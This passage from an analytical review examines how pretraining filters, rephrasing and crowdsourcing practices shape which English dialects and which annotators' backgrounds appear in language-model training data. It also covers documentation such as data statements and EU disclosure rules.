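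Two further results fit this explanation, though neither team tested it. In Deas and colleagues' experiment, the filters that mix Wikipedia with other reference texts still gave AAL lower scores, as did the Wikipedia perplexity filter, which checks sequences of words as well as which words occur. Lucy and colleagues found only a modest correlation, 0.38, between the topics that their Wikipedia classifier and their Wikipedia perplexity filter scored highly. The exceptions are therefore poor evidence that a Wikipedia-based filter treats AAL fairly.

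A second experiment used texts of known origin: interview transcripts, rap lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. These results show that register affects scores within AAL. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of dialect because it included no mainstream English interviews, lyrics or tweets for comparison. A cleaner test would give the filters the same content in both varieties.

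The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* concludes that filtering "effectively filters out minority dialects". The blocklist figures support this for pages that contain certain words. For quality classifiers, the evidence on topic and place is much better than the evidence on dialect.

### What developers gain from filtering

Training on unfiltered text wastes computing power and exposes a model to a great deal of abuse and pornography. Filtering also improves results on standard tests. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained identical small models on FineWeb pages with either high or low educational scores. The model trained on high-scoring pages averaged 11.82 points across 12 benchmarks, and the one trained on low-scoring pages averaged 8.83. *Repetition over Diversity*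 (2026) reports a similar advantage in German, where text is scarcer, with several passes over a small, strictly filtered corpus producing better models than one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered one.

Such tests miss some losses. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks, which draw on exam questions and video captions, are unlikely to contain AAL, so a developer who chooses filters by benchmark score sees no penalty for removing it. Filtering for safety can also defeat its purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an experiment by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which models trained without toxic text became worse at recognising it, the danger Goldberg described.

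Mohri and colleagues question whether filtering will remain necessary. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same sample. Small models did better with filtered text, but models of 330 million parameters or more did better with raw text after enough passes over the data. Adding pages with randomly shuffled words even improved the larger models. The researchers argue that a large enough network can learn from bad text without interfering with what it learns from good text.

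The experiment measured success by how well the models predicted C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks, so it showed that the discarded pages helped models predict the kind of text that filters keep. It did not test how well the models predicted the language varieties that filters remove, where the benefit could well be greater.

The finding has little practical effect for now. Mohri and colleagues project that, on a pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would outperform text passed through RefinedWeb's filters only with about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. Light filtering is a more immediate compromise. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a corpus of openly licensed text, applied DCLM's classifier to its web pages with an extremely low threshold, so that it removed only noise.

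### Do filters or the supply of text matter more?

Deas and colleagues suggest that a corpus's sources may affect its share of AAL more than the filters do. Their counts can be used to check this for two filters, though the dialect classifier makes many mistakes.

C4's blocklist removed a large part of the African American Language (AAL) in the corpus, but there was very little to begin with. Pages that count as AAL make up 0.07 per cent of the corpus, and without the blocklist they would make up 0.11 per cent.

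An educational filter has a much greater effect. Pages that count as AAL are about 30 times rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, which its developers filtered to make it, so such a page was about 30 times less likely to be kept than the average page. Many of these pages were surely lists or spam, but a shortage of AAL on the web could not explain the difference, because both corpora come from the same web pages.

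Geographic skew depends more on how many websites each region supplies than on filtering. The largest regional gap that Lucy and colleagues report for any filter is a factor of 2.4, between East Asia and Northern Europe. In the same data, American websites outnumber Nigerian ones by a hundred to one, and loosening the tested filters would do little to change that.

Nobody outside the companies can make these comparisons for most commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers usually do not release their filtering code or results, and that recent descriptions of the filtering are often only a sentence or two long.

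### Rephrased web text

Developers increasingly rewrite web pages as well as selecting them. They prompt a language model to rewrite a page, then add the result to the training corpus. According to Niklaus and colleagues, Nemotron-CC's developers rephrased two trillion tokens for that corpus, and several recent models were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rephrasing method that contributed to the 7-trillion-token corpus for AFM4.5B, a commercial model from Arcee AI.

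The prompts often specify a variety of English. One Nemotron-CC prompt specifies the formal English of Wikipedia. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses a prompt for clear, coherent, well-structured English in a similar style and compares the effect to aggressive filtering. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the model rewrites every page as an English Wikipedia article, which shortens the average page from 1,243 tokens to 708.

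Rewriting pages in formal English can remove dialect more thoroughly than filtering does. A filter leaves the wording of the pages it keeps unchanged, whereas a rewrite preserves the information but replaces the language. "I be in my office at 7.30" would lose its AAL grammar, and would also lose its meaning if the model misread the habitual *be*. A prompt that doesn't mention formality may have the same result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six open models it tested favoured standard American English even when the user wrote in AAL.

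Developers usually mix rewritten pages with original ones, which limits the loss. If half the corpus is rewrites with no AAL, AAL's share is half what it would have been. The risk grows if later models train on the output of earlier ones. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained repeatedly on synthetic text gradually lost the rare parts of the original distribution, which in a web corpus include minority varieties.

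Formal English does not appear to explain why rephrasing helps. Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriting prompts by training a small model on equal parts original and rewritten text. The Wikipedia prompt led to an average score of 13.14, below the 13.77 for DCLM's filtered but unrewritten pages. A prompt to continue a page in its existing style scored 13.73. The best results came from turning pages into mathematical problems (15.31) or tables with a question and answer (14.83). These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure what a model loses when its training text becomes more uniform, but the results give developers little reason to insist on Wikipedia's style.

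## Where do crowd workers live, and are they native speakers?

Developers could ask crowd workers which languages and dialects they speak before using their work, but most of the evidence about workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) comes from surveys that researchers posted there as paid tasks.

### Countries on MTurk and its competitors

*Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2010) reports that about 50 per cent of MTurk workers in 2010 came from the United States and 40 per cent from India. In *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2018) put the two countries' combined share at over 80 per cent. They think this was probably because workers in other countries could receive their earnings only as Amazon gift cards.

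By 2018 the balance between the two countries had shifted, with 75 per cent of workers in the United States and 16 per cent in India. Others were in countries including Canada, Britain, the Philippines and Germany. These figures come from a 2018 study by Difallah and colleagues, quoted in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025). The 2025 paper collected no demographics from its own annotators, so it describes them with seven-year-old averages for the whole platform.

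Part of the shift may come from how researchers ran the surveys. The mix of workers seems to vary by hour and day of the week, as Posch and colleagues note, so a task posted during the American working day will probably reach fewer people in India. The surveys also count workers, not how much work they did. Ipeirotis found that Indian workers were more likely to depend on MTurk as their main income, while most Americans used it to supplement other income. If the Indian workers also worked longer hours, their share of the data was larger than their share of the workforce.

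Other platforms had a very different workforce. Posch and colleagues cite an estimate that CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, earned about as much from small tasks as MTurk. They also cite an earlier survey in which only 2.8 per cent of CrowdFlower's workers were American and 8.5 per cent Indian. When they began their own survey in 2016, Venezuela was the most active country on CrowdFlower. On Microworkers, a smaller platform, Indonesia, Bangladesh, India and the United States together supplied 60 per cent of the workers. Describing a dataset as "crowd-sourced" therefore doesn't indicate where its workers lived unless the description also names the platform.

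Posch and colleagues had reason to doubt CrowdFlower's assumption that all its workers knew English well enough for any task. They twice collected 900 responses in each of ten countries, with four attention checks to catch people who clicked at random or did not know enough English to follow the task. In the first round, 20 per cent of American and 55 per cent of Indonesian respondents failed at least one check. The researchers could not tell whether these respondents were careless or had poor English, and they did not ask which languages the workers spoke.

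### A census of bilingual workers

In *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Pavlick, Post and colleagues (2014) asked workers about language and tested their answers. They expected an ordinary survey to fail because many workers would never see it, others would skip it because of the low pay, and nobody could verify the remaining answers. So they offered several months of real work instead.

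The researchers chose the 100 languages with the most Wikipedia articles and collected 10,000 common words in each. Each task paid 15 cents for translating ten words into English, and three workers did each set. Before translating, workers said whether they were native speakers of the language and of English, how long they had spoken each, and where they lived. The program also estimated their location from their IP address. Over three and a half months, 5,281 workers completed 256,604 assignments.

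Pavlick and colleagues could place 4,983 of these workers in a single country. Of these, 1,998 (40 per cent) were in India, 866 (17 per cent) in the United States and 142 in the Philippines. Among the 3,216 workers who named exactly one native language, 689 (21 per cent) named English, followed by Tamil with 253, Malayalam with 219 and Hindi with 149. Hindi has many times more native speakers than Malayalam, so the Indian workers were not a cross-section of India. The shortage of Hindi speakers can't be explained by their running out of tasks sooner, because workers finished the Tamil and Malayalam tasks first.

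These percentages describe people who came for translation work. An American who spoke only English had no reason to accept a task in Tamil or Swedish, which explains why the American share is so far below the 50 per cent that Ipeirotis found. Pavlick and colleagues defend their sample by arguing that almost all work on MTurk was in English, so few workers would have spoken only another language. That is reasonable, but the sample still underrepresents workers who spoke only English. The figure of 21 per cent therefore does not show who wrote an English dataset, especially one restricted to workers in the United States.

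To test the workers' skills, Pavlick and colleagues hid two words with known translations in most tasks. They took these from the titles of matching Wikipedia articles in different languages, such as English and German. An exact match counted as correct, and otherwise three more workers judged whether the answer was a synonym. A task with two such words scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The team averaged each worker's scores and then took the average across workers, so that a few very active people would not dominate. If one worker averaged 0.9 over 100 tasks and another scored 0.5 on a single task, the result would be 0.7, whereas a plain average over the tasks would be almost 0.9.

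Some workers used machine translation to complete the tasks. The tasks displayed words as images to prevent copying, but anyone who could type the script could still enter them into Google Translate. Pavlick and colleagues compared every worker's answers with Google's and removed the 500 workers with the greatest overlap, all above 70 per cent.

They then checked whether workers who lived where many others spoke the language scored higher. The table shows the average score for some of the languages, with the number of workers in brackets.

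| Language | Workers in a country with many speakers | Workers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.65 (273) | 0.25 (2) |
| Arabic | 0.74 (60) | 0.60 (45) |
| Amharic | 0.14 (16) | 0.01 (99) |
| Irish | 0.74 (54) | 0.71 (47) |
| Swedish | 0.73 (54) | 0.71 (45) |
| French | 0.75 (170) | 0.82 (11) |

Pavlick and colleagues could compare workers inside and outside the right region for 19 of the 20 languages they list. Workers in the region scored higher in 12, and only three of the differences were significant at the 5 per cent level. These figures only weakly support their conclusion that workers in the right region typically did better.

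The success of out-of-region workers in translating Irish is also hard to believe, since 36 of the 47 were in India, where hardly anyone speaks the language. Pavlick and colleagues attribute it to machine translation that the check missed. For Amharic, 70 workers were in India, and the out-of-region group got almost nothing right. People evidently accepted paid tasks in languages they did not know. The team therefore recommends combining a country restriction with hidden test words and a comparison with machine translation.

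They judged that 13 languages had enough quick and accurate workers for immediate research. Four of these are Indian (Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu), and none is indigenous to Africa. Crowdsourced text was also limited to relatively few languages in later datasets. *Beyond Counting Datasets* (Yu, Asai and colleagues, 2022) examined 156 labelled datasets covering 222 languages and found that crowd workers had written the input text in only 33 of those languages.

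### Does a location in the United States or Canada guarantee a native speaker?

Many requesters of English text accepted only workers located in "US or Canada". Rogers notes in a footnote that this does not guarantee that the workers are even native speakers. Canada, for example, has millions of native speakers of French.

Immigrants can pass a location filter without misreporting where they live. Pavlick and colleagues found that workers in the United States reported 61 native languages. Their study sought out bilinguals, so it does not show how common such workers were on English tasks, but all of them would have met a requirement to be in the United States.

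Other workers met the location requirement dishonestly. In 2019, Amazon's *MTurk Worker Tips* listed giving a false location at registration and letting other people use one's account among the more common account problems. Amazon could ask a worker to correct the location or could close the account. The post does not include figures for how many workers did either.

A rough calculation suggests that a small number of workers with false locations would matter little unless they were unusually productive. Suppose that 5 per cent of the workers in India had registered as Americans (an invented figure). With the 2018 shares of 75 per cent for the US and 16 per cent for India, they would make up about 1 per cent of the workers who passed a US filter. If each of them did ten times as much work as the average American worker, they would supply nearly 10 per cent of the data.

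There is also evidence that the filter worked well. Vaish and Monroy-Hernández (2017), in *CrowdTone*, hired MTurk workers to improve the tone of emails. To exclude people who did not speak English, they accepted only workers in the United States with an approval rate of 95 per cent. Of the selected workers, 99 per cent said they were native English speakers, and all rated themselves expert and fluent.

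However, the 99 per cent is self-reported, and anyone who lied about living in the United States would have had reason to lie about this too. The task may also have attracted people confident in their English. Workers who choose to rewrite a stranger's email to a professor are probably better writers than those who choose to label pictures. About a fifth of Americans speak a language other than English at home, so a random sample of residents would be unlikely to reach 99 per cent.

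Even with those reservations, the result makes it likely that most people who passed a US filter were native speakers. But as Rogers points out, the filter doesn't guarantee this, so a requester who needs native speakers has to test for them. The email workers' answer is also compatible with any mixture of Appalachian English, AAL and standard English.

### Indian English, Nigerian English and the "native speaker"

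A native speaker is usually defined as a person who acquired a language in early childhood. This definition fits people who grew up with one language at home and at school better than it fits people with several native languages. About one in eleven of the workers who named a native language (326 people) told Pavlick and colleagues that they had two or more, and the team left them out of its table of native languages.

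The difficulty affects far more people in India and Nigeria. English is the official language of Nigeria and one of two official languages of India's central government, and many schools in both countries teach in it. A woman in Chennai may have spoken Tamil at home, started school in English at four, and done nearly all her reading and writing in English since. If a survey asks for her native language, she will probably answer Tamil. A man in Lagos may have grown up speaking Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English at the same time. Either could count as a native speaker of English, depending on whether the researcher defines a native language as the first one a person learned, one they learned early, or the one they use best.

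People also use "native" to mean "like an American or a Briton". In that sense, Indian English cannot have native speakers, because its conventions count as mistakes. Pavlick and colleagues print four translations of a Hindi sentence about Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, and one calls the tests "an act of redressal". *Redressal* is an ordinary word in Indian English (companies and government departments have "grievance redressal" offices), but many American editors would change it to *redress*. Pavlick and colleagues describe the translations as having fixable errors but don't mention this word. A requester who rejected such work would also have lowered the worker's approval rate, which could have shut the worker out of later tasks.

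The concept of a native speaker is still useful because people who learned a variety as children tend to have reliable intuitions about what sounds natural in it. This is why Deas and colleagues asked native speakers of AAL to judge their documents. But those intuitions are specific to that variety. A native English speaker from Glasgow has no special authority on Lagos English and would be a poor judge of whether *redressal* is normal in Delhi.

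Native status is also different from fluency. The emails for Vaish and Monroy-Hernández's experiment came from 22 employees of their organisation, of whom 35 per cent were native speakers of English and 86 per cent considered themselves fluent or expert. Admitting only native speakers would have excluded more than half of those who considered themselves fluent or expert.

Asking workers whether they are "native" speakers would tell a requester less than asking which languages they spoke before starting school, where they went to school, and which language they write in every day. Pavlick and colleagues collected some of this information by asking how many years people had spoken English.

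### How American crowd workers differ from other Americans

Even if every worker who passes a US filter is a native speaker, the group may not resemble the country's population. *Mintaka* (Sen, Aji and Saffari, 2022) provides unusually good evidence on one dataset. MTurk workers in the United States wrote its 20,000 questions with answers in English, including "Is Mont Blanc taller than Mount Rainier?" Sen and colleagues invited the 516 workers who wrote the complex questions to take a demographic survey, and 400 did.

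Of those 400, 61 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 32 per cent of the population in the census figures that Sen and colleagues cite. Black workers made up 7 per cent, compared with 13 per cent of the population, Hispanic workers 6 per cent, compared with 19, and Asian workers 10 per cent, compared with 6. Men used 58 per cent of the accounts and women 42 per cent.

The ages differ even more from the national distribution. The table compares Mintaka's writers with the 6,325 respondents to an online survey in *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) and with census estimates for adults from the same paper.

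| Age | Mintaka's writers | Online survey | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| 25 to 44 | 71% | 61% | 34% |
| 45 to 64 | 23% | 20% | 32% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 3% | 22% |

Both samples heavily overrepresent people aged 25 to 44 and include hardly anyone over 65. The youngest adults are scarce in Mintaka but slightly overrepresented in the other survey. For Mintaka, Sen and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks, which may have excluded many people who had recently turned 18.

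The survey included no question about language or dialect. Seven per cent of the 400 respondents, or 28 people, were Black. If about 80 per cent of African Americans speak AAL, the figure Deas and colleagues use, about 22 of the respondents would speak it. But they were writing quiz questions for pay, and most people would use standard English for that task.

The writers' country is much easier to see in what they wrote about. The United States is the most frequent subject in Mintaka's questions, with 1,495 mentions, followed by the American presidency with 565 and the Super Bowl with 345. Sen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They paid professional translators to translate the questions into eight other languages, so a system that learns from the Hindi or Arabic version also learns from questions about American football. They could not use MTurk workers for the translations because early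 trials gave poor results and some languages, such as Japanese, had too few workers.

The people who write a dataset can differ from the platform's workers as a whole. Difallah and colleagues found that 55 per cent of American MTurk workers were women, but most of Mintaka's writers were men. Topics such as sport and video games may have attracted more men, or the strict entry requirements may have favoured them.

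Surveys run on MTurk have a sampling bias. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed the first 207 American workers to see its task, and warns that people who logged on often were more likely to be included. This makes the sample less representative of the whole workforce, but it may make it a better guide to who wrote a dataset, since frequent users were probably quick to accept other tasks too.

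Some of the imbalance comes from people's reasons for doing this work. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to MTurk in 2015 because an illness made it necessary to work from home. Kauffman writes that the work attracted single parents, carers and people with disabilities because it was flexible and they faced barriers to ordinary jobs. Kauffman gives no percentages, but these accounts make it unlikely that MTurk workers were representative of the population.

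Posch and colleagues cite studies in which American MTurk workers resembled the general population more closely than university students did, though less closely than members of internet survey panels. MTurk workers may therefore have provided a wider range of English than graduate students would have if they had written the datasets.

### How a few workers can write most of a dataset

Unlike a survey of workers, which gives each person equal weight, a dataset gives more weight to those who contribute more. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Oppenlaender, Milland and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies in which a relatively small group of professionals completed a large share of MTurk's tasks. The same can happen within a single dataset. Rogers cites Geva and colleagues (2019) on cases in which a small number of workers wrote large parts of the data and left traces that models learned.

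Suppose that 100 people write a dataset, that five of them write 16 per cent each, and that the other 95 divide the remaining 20 per cent equally. One way to measure the concentration is to calculate the effective number of writers,

n_eff = 1/Σᵢ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share that person i wrote. If all 100 wrote the same amount, the result would be 100. In this invented case it is 7.8, so the dataset is about as concentrated as one by eight people who contributed equally. If one of the five main writers is Canadian, 16 per cent of the dataset is in Canadian English, even though a survey of the writers would count that person as 1 per cent.

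Test results can also be misleading when a few workers write most of a dataset. Developers commonly train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. If the same workers dominate both parts, the model can score higher by learning their favourite phrases. The score will then overstate how well it handles English written by other people.

Requesters who demanded experience made it more likely that a few workers would write much of a dataset. For Mintaka, Sen and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks on the platform, but they let each worker complete only one five-question task for each combination of eight topics and eight types of complex question. Nobody could write more than 320 of the dataset's 16,000 complex questions, or 2 per cent, and the average writer produced about 34.

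### Answers written with AI

Even a complete record of the workers may not describe the text they submit, because some may use AI models to write it. The Next Web reported that, in a 2023 study by academics in Switzerland, up to 46 per cent of MTurk workers were using AI models to complete their tasks. That figure is the top of an estimate, so the outlet's summary, "nearly half the workers", slightly overstates it. AI models have improved a lot in the three years since, so the share on writing tasks could well be higher today, though the article gives no later measurement.

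Crowd workers were submitting machine output before chatbots existed. Pavlick and colleagues removed 500 workers, more than 9 per cent of their workforce, for relying on Google Translate, and the Irish results suggest that they missed others. Amazon's rules required workers to use their own judgement and prohibited robots and scripts as a substitute, but a requester who receives a fluent paragraph cannot easily tell who or what wrote it.

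Workers' use of chatbots affects the variety of language in a dataset more than where the workers live. If a worker in Hyderabad and one in Houston paste the same request into the same chatbot, they will submit similar English, without any dialect they would have used themselves. A demographic survey would still record one Indian and one American. A written language test would not detect the chatbot use, because a chatbot can pass the test too.

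This problem affects labels less than written answers, because a rating of 4 out of 5 contains no dialect. But if a model generated the rating, it reflects how the model ranks the answers, not how they sound to a person from any particular place.

### Who supplies post-training data now?

MTurk had been declining for years before it closed. Krista Pawloski, a data worker who organises others through the advocacy group Turkopticon, said that many workers had already moved to competing platforms. The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models. These newer firms sell selected workforces and expert judgement, whereas MTurk offered a few cents per task.

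Prolific began in 2014 as a source of participants for academic studies. In *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, Asplund, a market researcher, describes its move into AI training and estimates its annualised revenue at about $350 million in April 2026. The figure does not come from the company. Prolific has recorded its participants' demographics, personality and cultural knowledge over many years, and hopes to sell this information to developers of AI companions, tutors and therapists.

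Prolific let requesters specify fluency in English, whereas MTurk assumed it. When Oppenlaender and colleagues ran the same survey on both platforms, nine of 170 people on MTurk failed the question "What planet do we live on?", while none of the 153 on Prolific did. Both groups had approval rates of at least 98 per cent. Earlier research cited by Posch and colleagues found that Prolific's workers were spread over more countries than MTurk's. These comparisons cover people who answered academic surveys, who may differ from the people who now write and rate answers for chatbots.

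Neither The Next Web nor Asplund gives the countries or native languages of those people. Without this information, outsiders cannot settle disputes such as whether chatbots picked up the word "delve" from annotators in a particular country. The experts in demand, such as lawyers, doctors and programmers, have spent years learning to write the standard language of their profession, so their text is likely to contain even less dialect than text from Mintaka's writers, most of whom already had degrees. A company that recruits experts worldwide could still collect text in several national standards, including those of India and Nigeria, if it does not treat their conventions as errors.

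## How often are writers and annotators described at all?

Most of the evidence about crowd workers comes from surveys of whole platforms, which cannot show who produced a particular dataset. For that, readers depend on what its creators recorded and published. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measures how often researchers publish these details.

### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

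The audit covers papers from 2018 to 2025 in the main conferences and one journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading professional society for NLP. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "annotator" and "MTurk", and found 1,995 candidate papers. Of these, 1,603 contained human annotation that the team could analyse. The team counted separate tasks when a paper's annotators worked under different instructions or on different data, which gave 2,667 tasks.

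Reading every paper by hand would have been very expensive. Twelve researchers coded a test set of 41 papers covering 72 tasks, at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time. They filled in 26 fields for each task, such as where the annotators came from and whether the paper gave their ages. At least two people coded each paper, and the group settled any disagreements.

The team gave six language models the same list of fields. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, matching 79.9 per cent of the agreed answers. Two people working independently matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.606 for the model and 0.585 for the people. Gemini then coded the large collection for €8,300, or about €4 per candidate paper.

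The model is therefore about as reliable as one human coder, at least on papers like those in the test set. The team started with 61 papers and dropped 20, either because coders could not agree on how many tasks a paper contained or because it contained more than three difficult tasks. The remaining 41 were probably easier than average.

Papers gave the source of their annotators for 90.4 per cent of tasks, more often than any other detail. "Source" here means only whether the annotators were crowd workers, the paper's authors, another group such as students, or a mixture. Papers reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0 per cent of tasks and their training for 18.7 per cent. The table shows how often papers reported details of language and background, using counts from the appendix.

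| Detail reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.7% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

(For language proficiency, the counts give a slightly lower total than the published 24.0 per cent.)

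Some of these rates are generous because of how the papers were coded. Residence counted as reported if a paper gave an indirect clue, such as the annotators' jobs at an American university. Education counted as reported if a paper described its annotators as highly expert, which was true of 855 tasks. Without those tasks, the education count would fall from 1,064 tasks to 209, or 8 per cent of the total.

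Coding errors also matter more when a rate is low. Gemini gave the wrong answer about age for two of the 64 tasks in the test set, an error rate of 3 per cent, and it found age reported for only 5.4 per cent of tasks in the large collection. The true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower, though age is clearly missing for the great majority of tasks.

None of the 26 fields concerns dialect. A paper that called its annotators "native English speakers" counted as reporting their proficiency, whether they came from Glasgow, Lagos or Atlanta. Researchers who don't report their annotators' proficiency are unlikely to report their dialect, so the share of tasks for which the annotators' dialect is known is probably well below 24 per cent.

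An annotator's background matters most for judgements about subjects such as hate speech, sarcasm and bias. Papers on these subjects reported annotators' language background slightly more often than other papers did, but their reporting was no better overall, and fewer than 35 per cent of them stated that the annotators were native speakers.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be too high for the field as a whole, because papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract may describe it more fully. They compared their collection with 1,085 annotation papers from a random sample of 3,000. The significant differences averaged about 5 percentage points, in no consistent direction, but the largest were 16 and 18 points. They also note that researchers may have collected details they did not report.

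### Did the 2022 checklist improve reporting?

ACL venues introduced a Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022 to make authors reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. To test whether reporting improved, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score,

score = (relevant details reported)/(relevant details).

If ten details are relevant to a task and the paper reports seven, the score is 0.7. The researchers then fitted a trend to the scores, allowing its level and slope to change in 2022.

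Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and modestly in 2022, then rose more slowly than before. The team found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement. Authors may already have been changing their habits, partly because NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021.

Another possible explanation is that a growing share of papers use annotators to evaluate a model's output, and these papers describe their annotators less fully than papers that create a dataset. But scores levelled off for both kinds of paper at about the same time, so the changing mix cannot be the whole explanation.

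The slower growth after 2022 is weak evidence against the checklist, because the earlier trend is based on only four years of data and a score that cannot exceed 1 has to level off eventually. The score is also a poor measure of how well papers report demographics. It includes age, gender, origin, residence and political orientation only for tasks about subjective or social language, so a paper on translation quality could omit all five without lowering its score.

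Reporting of age and gender rose from about 1 per cent of tasks before 2022 to 7 or 8 per cent afterwards. A comparison of two four-year periods cannot show whether the checklist caused the increase. The smaller rise for country of residence was not statistically significant.

### Data statements

Researchers have had a standard form for describing writers and annotators since 2018, when Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every new dataset come with a structured description of its language and the people behind it. They cite surveys of two conferences, from 2009 and 2015, in which 33 to 81 per cent of papers did not even name the language they studied, and the unnamed language always appeared to be English.

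A data statement has nine fields. Bender and Friedman demonstrated them on about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had collected and labelled for hate speech.

| Field | What it should contain | Answer for the hate speech tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the creators chose, and why | Results of searches for contentious terms, plus the timelines of some prolific users of those terms |
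| Language variety | A standard code such as en-US, and a description in words | At least mainstream Australian and American English; no information on other varieties |
| Speaker demographic | Number of writers or speakers; their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and class; any speech disorders | More than 1,500 accounts; writers probably mostly white; no direct information on gender or class |
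| Annotator demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, class and relevant training | 1,065 crowd workers, with only their country known; 16 experts, with full details |
| Speech situation | Time, place, medium, spontaneity and intended audience | Informal tweets from 2013 to 2015, about 23% of them reactions to an Australian television show |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Mainly Islam in the racist tweets; the television show and denials of sexism in the sexist ones |
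| Recording quality | Equipment and background noise | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else relevant, such as the curators' background | Not applicable |
| Provenance appendix | Data statements for any source datasets | Not applicable |

The description in words is important because the standard codes are coarse. For example, en-US covers both "I am usually in my office at 7.30" and "I be in my office at 7.30". Bender and Friedman give "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California" as an example of a fuller description.

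According to the entry on annotators, 12 of the 16 experts gave Danish as their only native language, and just one named English, alongside Danish. The experts were chosen for their knowledge of feminism, and they may have judged the tweets well. But a developer who wants to moderate American posts would need to know that nearly all the experts had learned English as a second language, since they might miss how a word comes across to the people who use it.

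Bender and Friedman also imagine a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American program for detecting disease outbreaks from tweets. The program performs badly because its language identifier, trained only on edited American and British English, discards most local tweets as "not English". The hospital's staff could have spotted the mismatch before installing the program if the identifier had come with a data statement. Lucy and colleagues found that real language identifiers also give lower scores to pages from some regions.

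Bender and Friedman suggest that researchers who reuse a dataset summarize its data statement in 60 to 100 words and refer to the full version. They acknowledge that documentation alone does not remove bias, and that nobody could measure the benefits of data statements before people adopted them.

### What a completed statement can leave open

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) followed the form for a dataset that tests language models for American stereotypes. The dataset contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention a historically disadvantaged group or an advantaged one. MTurk workers wrote the pairs, and five other workers checked each one. A pair stayed if at least three of the six people, including its writer, considered it valid and a majority agreed on the type of bias.

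In the data statement, Nangia and colleagues say they accepted only workers in the United States with at least 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 98 per cent. They did not ask which varieties of English the workers used, but assume from the location requirement that most of the examples are in American English. Having read the sentences, they judge that most or all fit standard written English. They collected no demographic information about the writers or the checkers.

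The statement therefore gives fairly good evidence about the sentences, which are mostly standard English, but very little about the people. It would still count as reporting both recruitment and residence under Kunilovskaya and colleagues' rules.

The missing demographics matter for a dataset about stereotypes. Race or colour is the subject of 516 pairs, about a third of the total. If 7 per cent of the workers were Black, the share among the Mintaka writers who answered a survey, six people chosen at random for a pair would have about a 65 per cent chance (0.93⁶) of including no Black workers. A stereotype that its targets recognise more readily than others do could then fail the vote, and nobody could check whether this had happened.

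Even so, the empty fields are useful. Bender and Friedman argue that stating which information is unavailable gives a better picture of a dataset than omitting the fields. Readers of this statement know that the variety is assumed and that the researchers never asked about it. Without it, they might assume that "US workers" were a cross-section of Americans.

### Disclosure rules in the European Union

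Conference checklists apply to developers of commercial models only if they publish papers, which they don't have to do. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, covering pretraining and post-training. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must complete.

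One of the Commission's aims is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, so that they can protect users from discrimination and respect linguistic and cultural diversity. But the form is much less detailed than a data statement. Developers must describe the languages in their data, with a focus on the EU's official languages, but the instructions do not mention dialects. Developers must give national, regional or demographic characteristics only where this information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to include.

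The requirements are stricter for pages collected by a developer's own crawler. The developer must describe the pages' geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics and list the domains that supplied the most content. For large companies, the list must cover the top 10 per cent of domains. But Common Crawl's archives fall under the heading for public datasets, where a name and a link are enough if the dataset is large. A developer can therefore rely heavily on Common Crawl without describing where its pages come from.

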